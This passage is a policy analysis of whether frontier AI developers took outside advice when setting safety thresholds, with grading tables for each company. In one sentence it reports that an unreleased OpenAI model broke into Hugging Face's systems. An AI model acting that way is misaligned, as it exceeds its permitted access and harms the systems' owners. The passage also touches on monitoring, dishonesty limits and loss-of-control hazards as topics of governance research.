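In February 2025, before the Paris summit, OpenAI reported on its voluntary commitments. It arranged the report by theme and did not directly discuss the trusted-actors clause. OpenAI wrote that over the past year it had gathered insights from real-world testing, "expert feedback" and new research. It was preparing a revised framework with refined thresholds.

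The feedback came before the revision, which fits the clause. But the passage is weak evidence of input, because OpenAI did not name the experts, say that they came from outside the company, or say that they had discussed thresholds.

The outsiders that OpenAI did name had other roles. METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests advanced models, had helped strengthen its risk assessments, and the British and American institutes had tested two of its models. The report connects only OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group with thresholds. This committee of company leaders evaluates "risk levels, thresholds, and mitigation strategies" and makes recommendations to senior management.

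In April 2025, under the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, OpenAI answered a more direct question about whether it used independent outside expertise to identify, assess and evaluate risks. It answered yes in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and referred to its description of how it tests models. There it listed the two government institutes, as well as METR, Apollo and more than 100 outside testers who had examined its GPT-4o model. It described the institutes and laboratories as adding a layer of "validation for key risks". When invited to give examples of outsiders who had helped to identify risks, OpenAI gave examples of testing.

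### The process behind OpenAI's thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had the same date as the G7 answers, 15 April 2025, and was more specific about advice. According to the framework, OpenAI uses a "holistic risk assessment" to decide which capabilities to track and to define their thresholds. The assessment draws on the company's own research and, "where appropriate", on feedback from others, including "the U.S. government and its partners", the Frontier Model Forum and similar groups, academics and independent specialists.

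This passage comes closer to the Seoul clause than any other from either company, because it names the home government and concerns the process that sets thresholds. Its phrase "where appropriate" also resembles the commitments' wording on home governments, "as appropriate."

OpenAI describes how the process works in general but does not report any particular consultation. It is unclear whether a government scientist spent months on the biology threshold, an official made one comment on a draft, or OpenAI never found it appropriate to ask. Anthropic's account in version 2.1 does report actual conversations, but they were about which capabilities to prioritise. OpenAI's passage earns the grade "named party" only if OpenAI had actually followed the process it describes.

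Outside experts can also influence the thresholds through OpenAI's threat models. For each hazard it tracks, OpenAI writes an account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, and uses it to set the thresholds. According to a footnote, these threat models draw on information from external experts as well as OpenAI's own teams. OpenAI again does not name the experts, and its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. In its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI thanked "external researchers and industry peers" for their insights, without saying who they were or what they had contributed.

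OpenAI did credit one outsider with a specific effect on version 2 of its framework. It wrote that Meta's published framework had partly informed its five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track most closely. The harm a capability could cause must be plausible, measurable, severe, new (people could not cause it in the same way without advanced AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI used these criteria to explain why persuasion was no longer on its list.

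The footnote clearly shows that OpenAI drew on a document Meta had published, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI consulted Meta. Commitment V covers learning from other companies' practice, while the trusted-actors clause covers input to the developer. The footnote also shows that OpenAI could name a source and say what it had affected, which it did not do for the experts it consulted.

OpenAI said that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, which gave it a strong reason to consult its home government. It said it would engage "US national security stakeholders" on how to assess the risk. At the same time, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects that needed more research and had no thresholds, although government advice could have helped it set a threshold for these weapons. In 2026 OpenAI repeated that it would engage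 national security stakeholders, but did not report what they had advised.

The framework's section on external participation covers three other activities. Third parties may evaluate a model, test its safeguards, or give the Safety Advisory Group an independent opinion on the evidence. These activities help OpenAI decide whether a model has reached a threshold or is safe to release, so they belong under commitment I.

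### The European Commission joins the list

OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained the basis for its approach to the most serious risks. In the new framework, OpenAI repeated its sentence about outside feedback with a longer list of governments: "the U.S. government, the European Commission and other government agencies".

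The Commission is not OpenAI's home government, but the clause allows developers to consult other trusted actors. The Commission also enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, which could make its comments harder to ignore than an ordinary adviser's. This role also makes it harder to tell whether a developer that changes its framework after hearing from the Commission is following advice or obeying the law. OpenAI lists legal guidance and requirements in the same sentence as the feedback.

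The sentence now appears in a section on identifying risks, just before the list of hazards, so it is better evidence of advice on hazards than on thresholds, which this framework calls "risk tiers". For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the two highest tiers largely repeat the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not credit anyone outside the company with helping to write them.

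A short section titled "Input from external experts" commits OpenAI to very little. The company "may solicit and obtain input" when it assesses risks or decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic had written in 2025 that it "will" seek such input. OpenAI's section mentions the tiers only when discussing tests of safeguards for a model that approaches or reaches a new tier.

OpenAI also says that the Safety Advisory Group, several senior managers and the company's executives can propose changes to the framework. The legal department oversees the process, and important changes go to a committee of the board and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. No outsider has a formal role. But OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for important changes within 30 days, and that would be a natural place to credit an outside adviser whose argument had led it to change a tier.

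### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the "Critical" thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company had just determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

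In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a "Critical" level. It was still working on the new version when Astra came close to a "Critical" level, and it judged Astra by its 2025 definition. Any outside advice on the new version came too late to affect the threshold OpenAI applied to Astra.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers write a structured argument for safety before continuing the most advanced training. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, explains how the company contains, monitors and safeguards its models from training to release.

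On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would assess its work from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The rules for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the publication of findings.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. The assessors' announced task is to evaluate what OpenAI has built and how well the company controls it. Wider access would make their assessments more reliable but would not by itself give them a say in the thresholds.

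### The passages graded

A grade of "none" means the passage identifies or thanks nobody for input. The table indicates where a passage describes only a plan or a general process.

| Passage | Party | Role | Grade | Counts under the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1: thanks for guidance | "External groups" | Not stated | Unnamed thanks | Not shown |
| Anthropic 2.1: choice of capabilities | Frontier Model Forum; unnamed experts and forecasters | Advice on hazards | Named party, for the Forum only | Yes, on weak evidence |
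| Anthropic 2.1: work towards a cyber threshold | Unnamed cyber experts | Calibrating a threshold (planned) | None | Not shown |
| Anthropic 2.1: input on assessments | Unnamed experts | Testing against a threshold (planned) | None | No; commitment I |
| Anthropic 2.1: notice about a model | US government | Receiving information (planned) | None | No; commitment VII |
| Anthropic 2.1: sensitive weapons list | AI safety institutes; Frontier Model Forum | Receiving information (planned) | None | No; commitment VII |
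| Anthropic 3.1: clearer research threshold | "Readers" | Calibrating a threshold | Unnamed thanks | Yes, if they were outsiders |
| Anthropic 3.4: review of Risk Reports | Independent reviewers, not named in the policy | Reviewing risk assessments | None | No; commitment I |
| Anthropic 3.4: changes to the policy | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Consultation on thresholds | Named party | No; commitment VI |
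| OpenAI, Paris report: planned revision | Unnamed experts | Not stated | Unnamed thanks | Not shown |
| OpenAI, G7 report: outside expertise | UK AISI, US CAISI, METR, Apollo Research | Testing against a threshold | Named party | No; commitment I |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2: risk assessment | US government; Frontier Model Forum; unnamed experts | Advice on hazards and thresholds (general process) | Named party, on a generous reading | Yes, on weak evidence |
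| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2: five criteria | Meta | Published work that OpenAI used | Documented effect, but not consultation | No; commitment V |
| OpenAI, announcement of version 2: thanks | "External researchers and industry peers" | Not stated | Unnamed thanks | Not shown |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: identifying risks | US government; European Commission; Frontier Model Forum | Advice on hazards (general process) | Named party, on a generous reading | Yes, on weak evidence |
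| OpenAI, embedded assessments | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | Assessing models and safeguards | Named party | No; commitment I |

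## What the other American developers reported

By December 2025, seven more American signatories had published a framework: Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and Magic. xAI gave the most specific account of outside help. In August 2025 it named four organisations, including a US government agency, and described what they had worked on. But it didn't credit anyone with its numeric limit, and in June 2026 it removed both the limit and the credits. Google DeepMind and Meta describe outside help in general terms, without naming an adviser. The main evidence on the other four is METR's survey of frameworks, which covers their thresholds better than their advisers.

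### Google DeepMind's experts and industry forums

Google DeepMind's best claim to outside input dates from the Paris deadline, when it announced version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "collaborated with experts in industry, academia, and government" since the first version, and presented the new version as a result of this work and of its experience applying the framework to its own models.

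Google DeepMind did not name the experts, but it said they had helped on three subjects: the risks, the tests for them, and the safeguards. An expert who explained how a cyberattack unfolds may also have influenced the cyber threshold, but the announcement does not show this. The first change listed in the announcement was a set of recommended security levels for protecting a model from theft once the model has reached a threshold.

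Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0 (2025), says that "where appropriate" the company "may engage" outside actors, including governments, to inform its development and deployment practices. Version 3.1 keeps this sentence almost unchanged. The sentence doesn't commit Google DeepMind to anything or mention thresholds. The overview in both versions lists documents that informed the framework. The list includes a link to METR's page about the Seoul commitments, but not the commitments themselves.

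The passage on industry forums is closer to the clause because it concerns how thresholds change. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind promised to review the framework at least once a year. The review draws, "as necessary", on sources such as research, test results and "information shared through industry forums". The company may then update the framework's hazards and thresholds.

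This is weaker than consultation. A consulted adviser sees the developer's threshold, or a draft of it, and can object, whereas information from a forum need not concern that threshold. For example, if another company told the forum that its latest model had helped novices with a laboratory task more than expected, Google DeepMind might lower its own biology threshold even if nobody at the forum had an opinion on where that threshold should be.

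Google DeepMind did not name the forums in this passage. The Frontier Model Forum is presumably one of them, since Google helped to found it and the framework's overview links to its technical reports. The Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) outlined proposed types of threshold, drawing on experts inside and outside the organisation. Three months later, its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) discussed when a model's biological capabilities may call for more testing or stronger safeguards, and gave initial guidance on using evidence to set such a threshold.

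A developer that followed this guidance might well choose a better threshold, but it would be applying general advice from a body that includes it and its competitors, and some of that advice could be its own view restated as industry consensus. Using a published paper in this way belongs under commitment V. It would be different if Google DeepMind had asked other members to comment on a draft threshold. That may have happened, but the passage contains no report of it.

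Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind may also lower the security it recommends for a model if other companies' comparable public models have weaker security.

Google DeepMind explains its general method for deriving thresholds, which is much the same as in its first framework. For each threshold in version 3.1, it also gives reasons for the recommended security level. On cyberattacks, for example, it argues that defenders can adapt, so the benefits of the highest security levels probably don't outweigh the harm to innovation. It gives no comparable reason for the threshold itself, which a model reaches when it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

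Version 3.1 also introduced a lower threshold, the "Tracked Capability Level", for risks that are significant but not severe. Google DeepMind did not credit an outside party when it introduced these levels in the framework. It had told the public about them in a note added to its announcement of version 3.0. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new levels but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

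### What SecureBio built and what xAI decided

xAI's framework at the Paris deadline was a draft with placeholders where the thresholds should have been. In the version dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills and gave the limit for each as "X%", followed by an example. The example for a virology test was 15%, compared with an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists. xAI planned to release an updated version within three months. The draft did not mention the Seoul commitments or credit any outside adviser.

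A version dated 20 August 2025, more than six months later, included actual limits. In it, xAI (2025) reported developing an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, some benign and some restricted, "in collaboration with SecureBio", a biosecurity non-profit. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions to be acceptable for release.

SecureBio helped build the measuring instrument, but xAI set the limit of 1 in 20, which it called "our risk acceptance criteria." xAI did not credit SecureBio or anyone else with the limit, or explain why it chose that number.

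Still, the choice of questions affects how strict a limit is. Take an invented benchmark with 200 restricted questions, on which a model passes if it answers no more than 9. The model refuses every blatant question but answers 1 in 5 of those disguised as ordinary research:

*40 disguised questions: 8 answers out of 200, or 4%, so the model passes*

*80 disguised questions: 16 answers out of 200, or 8%, so the model fails*

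The model and the limit are the same in both cases. SecureBio helped develop the questions, so it probably helped determine how hard the limit was to meet, even if nobody asked its opinion of the limit itself. That is a good reason to count its work under the trusted-actors clause, but only for the benchmark.

Results from another benchmark show how much the questions can matter. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator, LatchBio, tested the company's Grok 4.6 model on 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but hid a hazard, for example in scientific data or mislabelled files. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of them, so it failed to refuse about 8 in 20. It was still the only model tested that scored above 50% both on refusing these tasks and on completing routine ones. A model with that record could still meet a limit of 1 in 20 on more obvious questions.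 LatchBio's work was testing, which belongs under commitment I.

Choosing the limit required different knowledge from writing the questions. Suppose a model had a 5% chance of answering each time somebody reworded a restricted question, and that the attempts were independent. After 14 attempts, the chance of at least one answer would be:

*1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%*

Whether that is tolerable depends on how many malicious people would try, how much one answer would help them, and how quickly xAI would notice. xAI did not report taking advice on any of these questions.

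*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August version, pointed out that xAI had also not specified whether the limit applied when users tried to trick the model into answering, or said whether it met the limit. Outsiders could not easily check whether it did, because the benchmark was internal.

xAI had a second limit, for the risk of losing control of a model. It required a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This figure matches the example in the February draft, "<50%", so xAI had it in mind before it credited any outsider in its framework.

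### The credits xAI removed

xAI gave outsiders more credit for helping it decide what its models should refuse to discuss. In the August version, it listed five "critical steps" towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting round controls on laboratory supplies or obtaining a listed pathogen. Filters would block detailed help with them. xAI had identified the steps "in close collaboration" with experts at SecureBio, the research organisation RAND, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

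NIST is a US government agency, so xAI was reporting actual help from its home government, whereas OpenAI had only described government feedback as part of a general process. xAI also named the organisations and connected them to a list that was not in the February draft, which earns the grade "documented effect". But the effect was on safeguards, because the steps determined which topics the filters blocked. xAI did not report that any of the four had advised on how many restricted questions a model could acceptably answer, or say whether it had paid them.

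In December 2025 xAI rewrote the framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. In the new version, xAI (2025) kept the limit and the four names. It also said that it consulted published standards and "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum", and gave protocols for adversarial testing as an example. This evidence has the same weakness as Google DeepMind's reference to industry forums.

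xAI changed one of its figures to match the law. In August the company had paid particular attention to requests that risked more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December it adopted the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The source of this change is clearer than the source of any advice that Anthropic or OpenAI reported, but it was a legal definition rather than advice.

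In the version dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) removed most of this. It no longer stated a numeric limit or mentioned SecureBio, RAND or EBRC, and it mentioned NIST only as a source of published standards. xAI had previously written that it worked with government bodies, academics and others to identify the critical steps, but now wrote only that it "works to identify" them.

xAI may still use SecureBio's benchmark and apply the old limit internally. It organised the new version around the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which may explain why it left some details out. But it refers to "risk tiers" and "thresholds" without saying where any of them lie. This is a more serious gap than the missing names, because setting thresholds is the firm promise in commitment II. Unless xAI states its thresholds elsewhere, a reader cannot tell what an adviser would be advising on.

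The new version lists "expert interviews and/or panels" and community consultations as possible ways for xAI to gather information about a risk. These could involve a wider range of people than the four organisations it used to name, but they are methods for assessing a model's risks, so they belong under commitment I.

### Meta's experts help to write the scenarios

In version 1.1 of its framework, dated 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) wrote that it was acting "in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" made in Seoul. It also explained more fully than Google DeepMind how it had set its thresholds. Meta first chose catastrophic outcomes to prevent, then worked out "threat scenarios" that could lead to them, then identified what a model would have to be able to do. A model reached the highest threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios.

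Meta wrote that "engagements with governments, external experts, and the wider AI community" informed its work on the scenarios, and that it held workshops to identify new outcomes and scenarios, with outside specialists where relevant. It did not name any of these governments or experts.

Advice on scenarios is different from advice on thresholds, even though Meta's thresholds depend on its scenarios. In one scenario, a model finds and exploits software flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. A security researcher could have told Meta that this was a realistic route to disaster without having a view on how much help from a model was too much. A model that cut the work from a month to a week might well contribute substantially to the attack, but it would not "uniquely enable" it, because the human team could still manage without the model.

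But each added scenario gives a model one more way to reach the threshold, so advice to add a scenario is relevant to the clause, as is the advice Anthropic took on which capabilities to prioritise. Meta's passage describes contact that had already happened, so it is weak evidence of input.

The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from April 2026. Meta described it as "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The section on scope cited the Seoul commitments in 2025 but no longer does. A model can now also reach the highest threshold if developing it further could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Meta did not attribute this change to outside advice where it defined the new threshold.

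Meta kept the sentence about governments and experts and added detail about what outsiders are supposed to do. According to a footnote about the workshops, work on certain catastrophic risks will "necessarily" involve government officials, because they have the expertise to assess those risks. This is firmer than Google DeepMind's "may engage", though Meta doesn't name a government or report a meeting.

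For large-scale fraud, inside and outside experts help Meta identify what currently limits scammers, such as the staff needed to move stolen money through many accounts. Meta then plans to test whether a model could remove that obstacle, and to set a threshold for the result. The experts' advice would directly inform the threshold, but Meta describes their role as identifying obstacles rather than choosing the threshold itself.

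For biological weapons, Meta used another tool from SecureBio. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark of 542 expert-written items that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions without also refusing harmless ones. As an illustrative example, Meta gave a minimum of 80% refusals or safe responses in ordinary use, and 40% when testers used typical methods of getting around the safeguards.

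| Developer | Benchmark | Unsafe answers the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025 | Internal, developed with SecureBio | Fewer than 1 in 20 |
| Meta, 2026 | SecureBio's BioTIER, ordinary use | Up to 4 in 20 |
| Meta, 2026 | SecureBio's BioTIER, under attack | Up to 12 in 20 |

The questions differ, so Meta's limits aren't necessarily laxer than xAI's. But the comparison shows that a benchmark alone does little to determine what limit a developer sets. Meta called its limits "risk acceptance criteria", the same phrase xAI had used, and did not explain why 80% was enough. It said outside experts had helped develop its refusal tests, but didn't report that SecureBio had recommended either figure.

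### Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Magic

Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and could get outside advice through it, but membership does not show that either got comments on a threshold that way. Neither company mentions an outside expert, contractor or government body in the passages METR quotes from their frameworks to show how their thresholds work. That is only slight evidence that they consulted nobody, because either company might give credit elsewhere.

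Microsoft does explain part of its approach. It sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk using descriptions instead of numbers, because it considers descriptions more flexible while the understanding of risk is still developing. For weapons, a model is rated "medium" if it gives some help to someone with a doctorate who is developing a known weapon. It is rated "high" if, for example, it gives someone with a general science education meaningful help in developing and delivering such a weapon.

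A specialist in weapons programmes could say whether that difference in education matters as much as Microsoft assumes. The expert with a doctorate may lack only one piece of information, while the person with a general education lacks years of laboratory practice. Microsoft does not address this question when it gives its reason for using descriptions. Amazon's general definition is shorter and says that its thresholds describe capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". Amazon thus states the purpose of the thresholds, but not how it decided where to set them.

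NVIDIA is the only one of the seven whose framework METR did not count as having capability thresholds. METR found that the framework emphasised risks in particular fields of use and based its risk categories on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy. NVIDIA may therefore have another kind of threshold, such as a level of overall risk, but METR describes no capability threshold that an outsider could have advised on.

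Magic described "illustrative" capability levels for four hazards and promised to develop detailed tests "based on input from relevant experts" before releasing advanced coding models. Tests normally belong under commitment I. But Magic's thresholds were as open to interpretation as Anthropic's weapons threshold, so experts who helped to choose a pass mark would in effect have helped to decide where the thresholds lay. The promise does not name the experts or show that Magic later consulted them.

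The Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Magic frameworks appear to have changed little between the Paris summit and the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of what signatories have published, gave update dates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none for these four. METR also found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks it surveyed. That category combines oversight inside and outside the company, so it does not show whether outsiders had input on thresholds.

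### The statements graded

The grades mean the same as they do for Anthropic and OpenAI. "Not established" means that the passages METR quotes on thresholds do not show whether the company took outside advice.

| Passage | Party | Role | Grade | Counts under the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, announcement of 2.0: collaboration | Unnamed experts in industry, academia and government | Advice on risks, tests and safeguards | Unnamed thanks | Not shown |
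| Google DeepMind 3.1: engaging outside actors | Governments and others | Informing development and release (possible) | None | Not shown |
| Google DeepMind 3.1: yearly review | Unnamed industry forums | Source of information on hazards and thresholds (general process) | None | No; commitment V |
| xAI, February 2025 draft | Nobody | None reported | None | Not reported |
| xAI, August 2025: question set | SecureBio | Building the measuring instrument | Documented effect, on the benchmark | Yes, for the benchmark only |
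| xAI, August 2025: limit of 1 in 20 | Nobody | None reported | None | Not reported |
| xAI, August 2025: critical steps | SecureBio, NIST, RAND, EBRC | Identifying what to block | Documented effect, on safeguards | No; safeguards only |
| xAI, December 2025: definition of catastrophe | State of California | Making law | Documented effect, but not advice | No; legal definition |
| xAI, June 2026: standards | NIST | Published work that xAI used | Named party, but not consultation | No; commitment V |
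| xAI, September 2026: test of Grok 4.6 | LatchBio | Testing a model's refusals | Named party | No; commitment I |
| Meta 1.1 and 2: threat scenarios | Unnamed governments and experts | Advice on hazards and scenarios | Unnamed thanks | Yes, on weak evidence |
| Meta 2: fraud | Unnamed experts | Finding obstacles on which Meta will base thresholds (planned) | None | Not shown |
| Meta 2: biology limits | SecureBio, through BioTIER | Published benchmark that Meta used | Documented effect, but not consultation | No; commitment V |
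| METR on Microsoft and Amazon: thresholds | Nobody in the passages quoted | None reported | None | Not established |
| METR on NVIDIA: risk categories | Nobody in the passages quoted | None reported | None | Not established |
| METR on Magic: detailed tests | "Relevant experts" | Advice on tests (planned) | None | Not shown |

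## Signatories outside the United States and signatories without a framework

By December 2025, nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries (G42, Cohere and Naver). METR listed IBM and Samsung separately because each had published a document that fell short of a framework for severe risks.

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
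|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published a related document (2) | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Little appears to have changed in 2026. Stelling and colleagues named the same six companies in a version of their study from early that year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), based on evidence gathered until 3 June, reports that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no public framework. The institute, an American non-profit, did not assess the other four.

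New laws mostly led companies that already had frameworks to write fuller ones. The Future of Life Institute linked updates by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching deadlines in the United States and the European Union. European rules could also produce frameworks that the public never sees. Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, and Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must supply a framework to the EU AI Office.

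### G42, METR and SaferAI

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, published its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. This framework is the clearest case of outsiders helping a developer write one. G42 says on its website that it built the framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". Stelling and colleagues, who carried out their study at SaferAI, disclose that SaferAI contributed to writing the framework. This is stronger evidence than a developer's thanks, because SaferAI has confirmed its own role.

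In the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, G42 is most specific about how it chose its hazards. Its initial list covered biological risks, cybersecurity and "autonomous operations in specialized fields". It then worked with METR and SaferAI to refine the list, favouring capabilities that could do a lot of harm and were feasible to measure and monitor. The final list contained only biological threats and cyberattacks. G42 said it might add thresholds later for autonomous operation and large-scale manipulation.

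G42 therefore took outside advice while removing autonomy from its list of hazards. It did not report what each organisation recommended, or whether either wanted to keep autonomy. But Stelling and colleagues praise G42 for naming the third parties that "influenced their decision to exclude" some hazards. SaferAI was one of those parties, so its staff were in a position to know whether the advice influenced the decision.

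The hazard that G42 postponed was systems making critical decisions without supervision, for instance in healthcare or defence. This differs somewhat from what other developers call autonomy, which includes models copying themselves across servers. Like OpenAI's criteria, G42's preference for measurable hazards can leave a severe hazard without a threshold because nobody has a good test for it.

G42 set thresholds for the two remaining hazards. A model reaches the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. G42 named public tests it would use, but not the scores that would cause concern.

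In its press release, G42 (2025) wrote that insights from METR and SaferAI had helped to shape "the governance and risk mitigation strategies", but it did not credit them with either threshold. Organisations that helped to write the framework probably saw the thresholds and may well have commented on them, but G42 doesn't report any comments. The evidence shows that outsiders influenced which hazards got a threshold, but not whether they influenced where G42 set each one.

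The public accounts also differ on autonomy. The press release listed "autonomous decision-making risks" among those the thresholds covered, although the framework had left them for later. According to The National's *Abu Dhabi G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025), outside experts contributed to the longer list, which included autonomous operations. If so, outsiders may have helped put autonomy on the list before METR and SaferAI helped G42 shorten it.

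G42 planned to reconsider the missing hazards in its regular reviews, including a yearly review by third parties. It would consider near misses, changes in industry standards and recommendations from "trusted external experts". The plan goes beyond what the Seoul commitments require.

The government of the United Arab Emirates does not appear in any of these accounts. G42 says it works with regulators in general, but Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that the company had asked regulators how much risk to accept.

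### Why Cohere left out the severest hazards

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, announced its framework on the last day of the Paris summit and linked it to the Seoul commitments. In the announcement, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks". Its examples of potential harms were discrimination in hiring, insecure code, malware and child sexual abuse material.

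Cohere (2025) set no thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomy, self-replication or help with biological weapons in its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*. It argued that studies of these risks were immature and often did not explain clearly how a model would lead to harm. For example, it said that research on biology had looked at access to information but not at the other steps in an attack, and had not systematically compared language models with the internet.

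Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had made the same argument two months earlier in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed four studies of whether language models help people to plan a biological attack. In one, RAND divided 45 people into groups, all with internet access and some also with a model. The groups with a model did not write significantly better plans. OpenAI found no significant benefit in a study of 100 people, while Anthropic reported a minor benefit but did not give full details. The remaining study pointed to a danger but had no comparison group.

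This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Cohere's. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and called for better ways to study future ones. Developers set thresholds in advance because a future model may be more dangerous than the current one. The paper also covered only biology, so it gives no reason to leave out nuclear weapons or self-replication.

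Cohere said it focused on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". By that standard, it should add a hazard once there is good evidence for it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks without human guidance. So automated attacks are no longer speculative, but Cohere would still have to assess whether its own models could carry them out.

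Cohere thanked researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute for reviewing its framework and giving feedback. They presumably read the passage on severe risks, but Cohere did not report what they thought of its decision to leave these hazards out. They may have agreed, objected without success, or commented only on other sections.

Ten of the paper's thirteen authors were also from outside Cohere. They came from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mistral. They helped produce the research behind Cohere's argument, but writing a paper about biology is different from advising a company on which hazards to track. The Ada Lovelace Institute was involved in both documents, so it knew the biology argument well when it reviewed Cohere's framework, but it was also a less independent check on that argument.

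Cohere did set a general standard for release, which it called its "bright line". A model is acceptable if tests show no significant decline in safety or security compared with earlier versions. If the previous model wrote insecure code in 10% of tasks, a new model with the same rate passes, whether or not that rate is tolerable. A new model could also be much better than its predecessor at planning a biological attack and still pass if no test measured that ability. Cohere did not attribute this standard to anyone outside the company.

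Cohere said its adversarial testing might include NIST and Humane Intelligence, which it described as independent. Customers could also impose additional thresholds before using a model. A bank, for example, may judge the risks to its own data well, but it has little reason to consider dangers to people who are not its customers. Cohere mentioned government agencies and AI safety institutes in general terms, but didn't report that the Canadian government had advised it on what risks to accept.

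### Naver's two frameworks

Naver, a South Korean internet company, published its first framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul summit. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called it South Korea's first attempt of its kind. Naver (2024) divided severe risks into loss of control, which it defined as the "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, such as the development of biochemical weapons.

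For loss of control, Naver would evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. This schedule set when to test a system but not what result would be intolerable. For misuse, Naver considered whether a system had a special purpose and how much it needed safeguards. Naver would not deploy a special-purpose system with a high need for safeguards.

Naver named Seoul National University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology as partners. It said work with universities, industry and others had produced Korean datasets and benchmarks for evaluating models. Better data could improve its tests, but Naver did not connect any partner with the sixfold figure or the rules on misuse. It did not mention advice from the South Korean government.

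Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on 7 July 2026, shifts the focus from models to the services built on them. Naver now sorts risks by who or what could be harmed (users, the public or the wider AI service ecosystem) and by what needs protection (life and safety, economic value or freedom from unjust discrimination). It based these categories on the misuse risks in the first version and dropped loss of control as a category.

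The old scheme ruled out using the riskiest systems. Under the new one, the strictest response is an impact assessment before a high-risk service launches, with further evaluations afterwards. Naver still checks services against its safety standards, but the new scheme sets no risk level at which the company says it will not launch a service. Naver attributed its new focus to the spread of AI in its services, the combination of several models in one service, and changes in regulation. These are reasons to add checks on services, but they don't explain why it removed loss of control.

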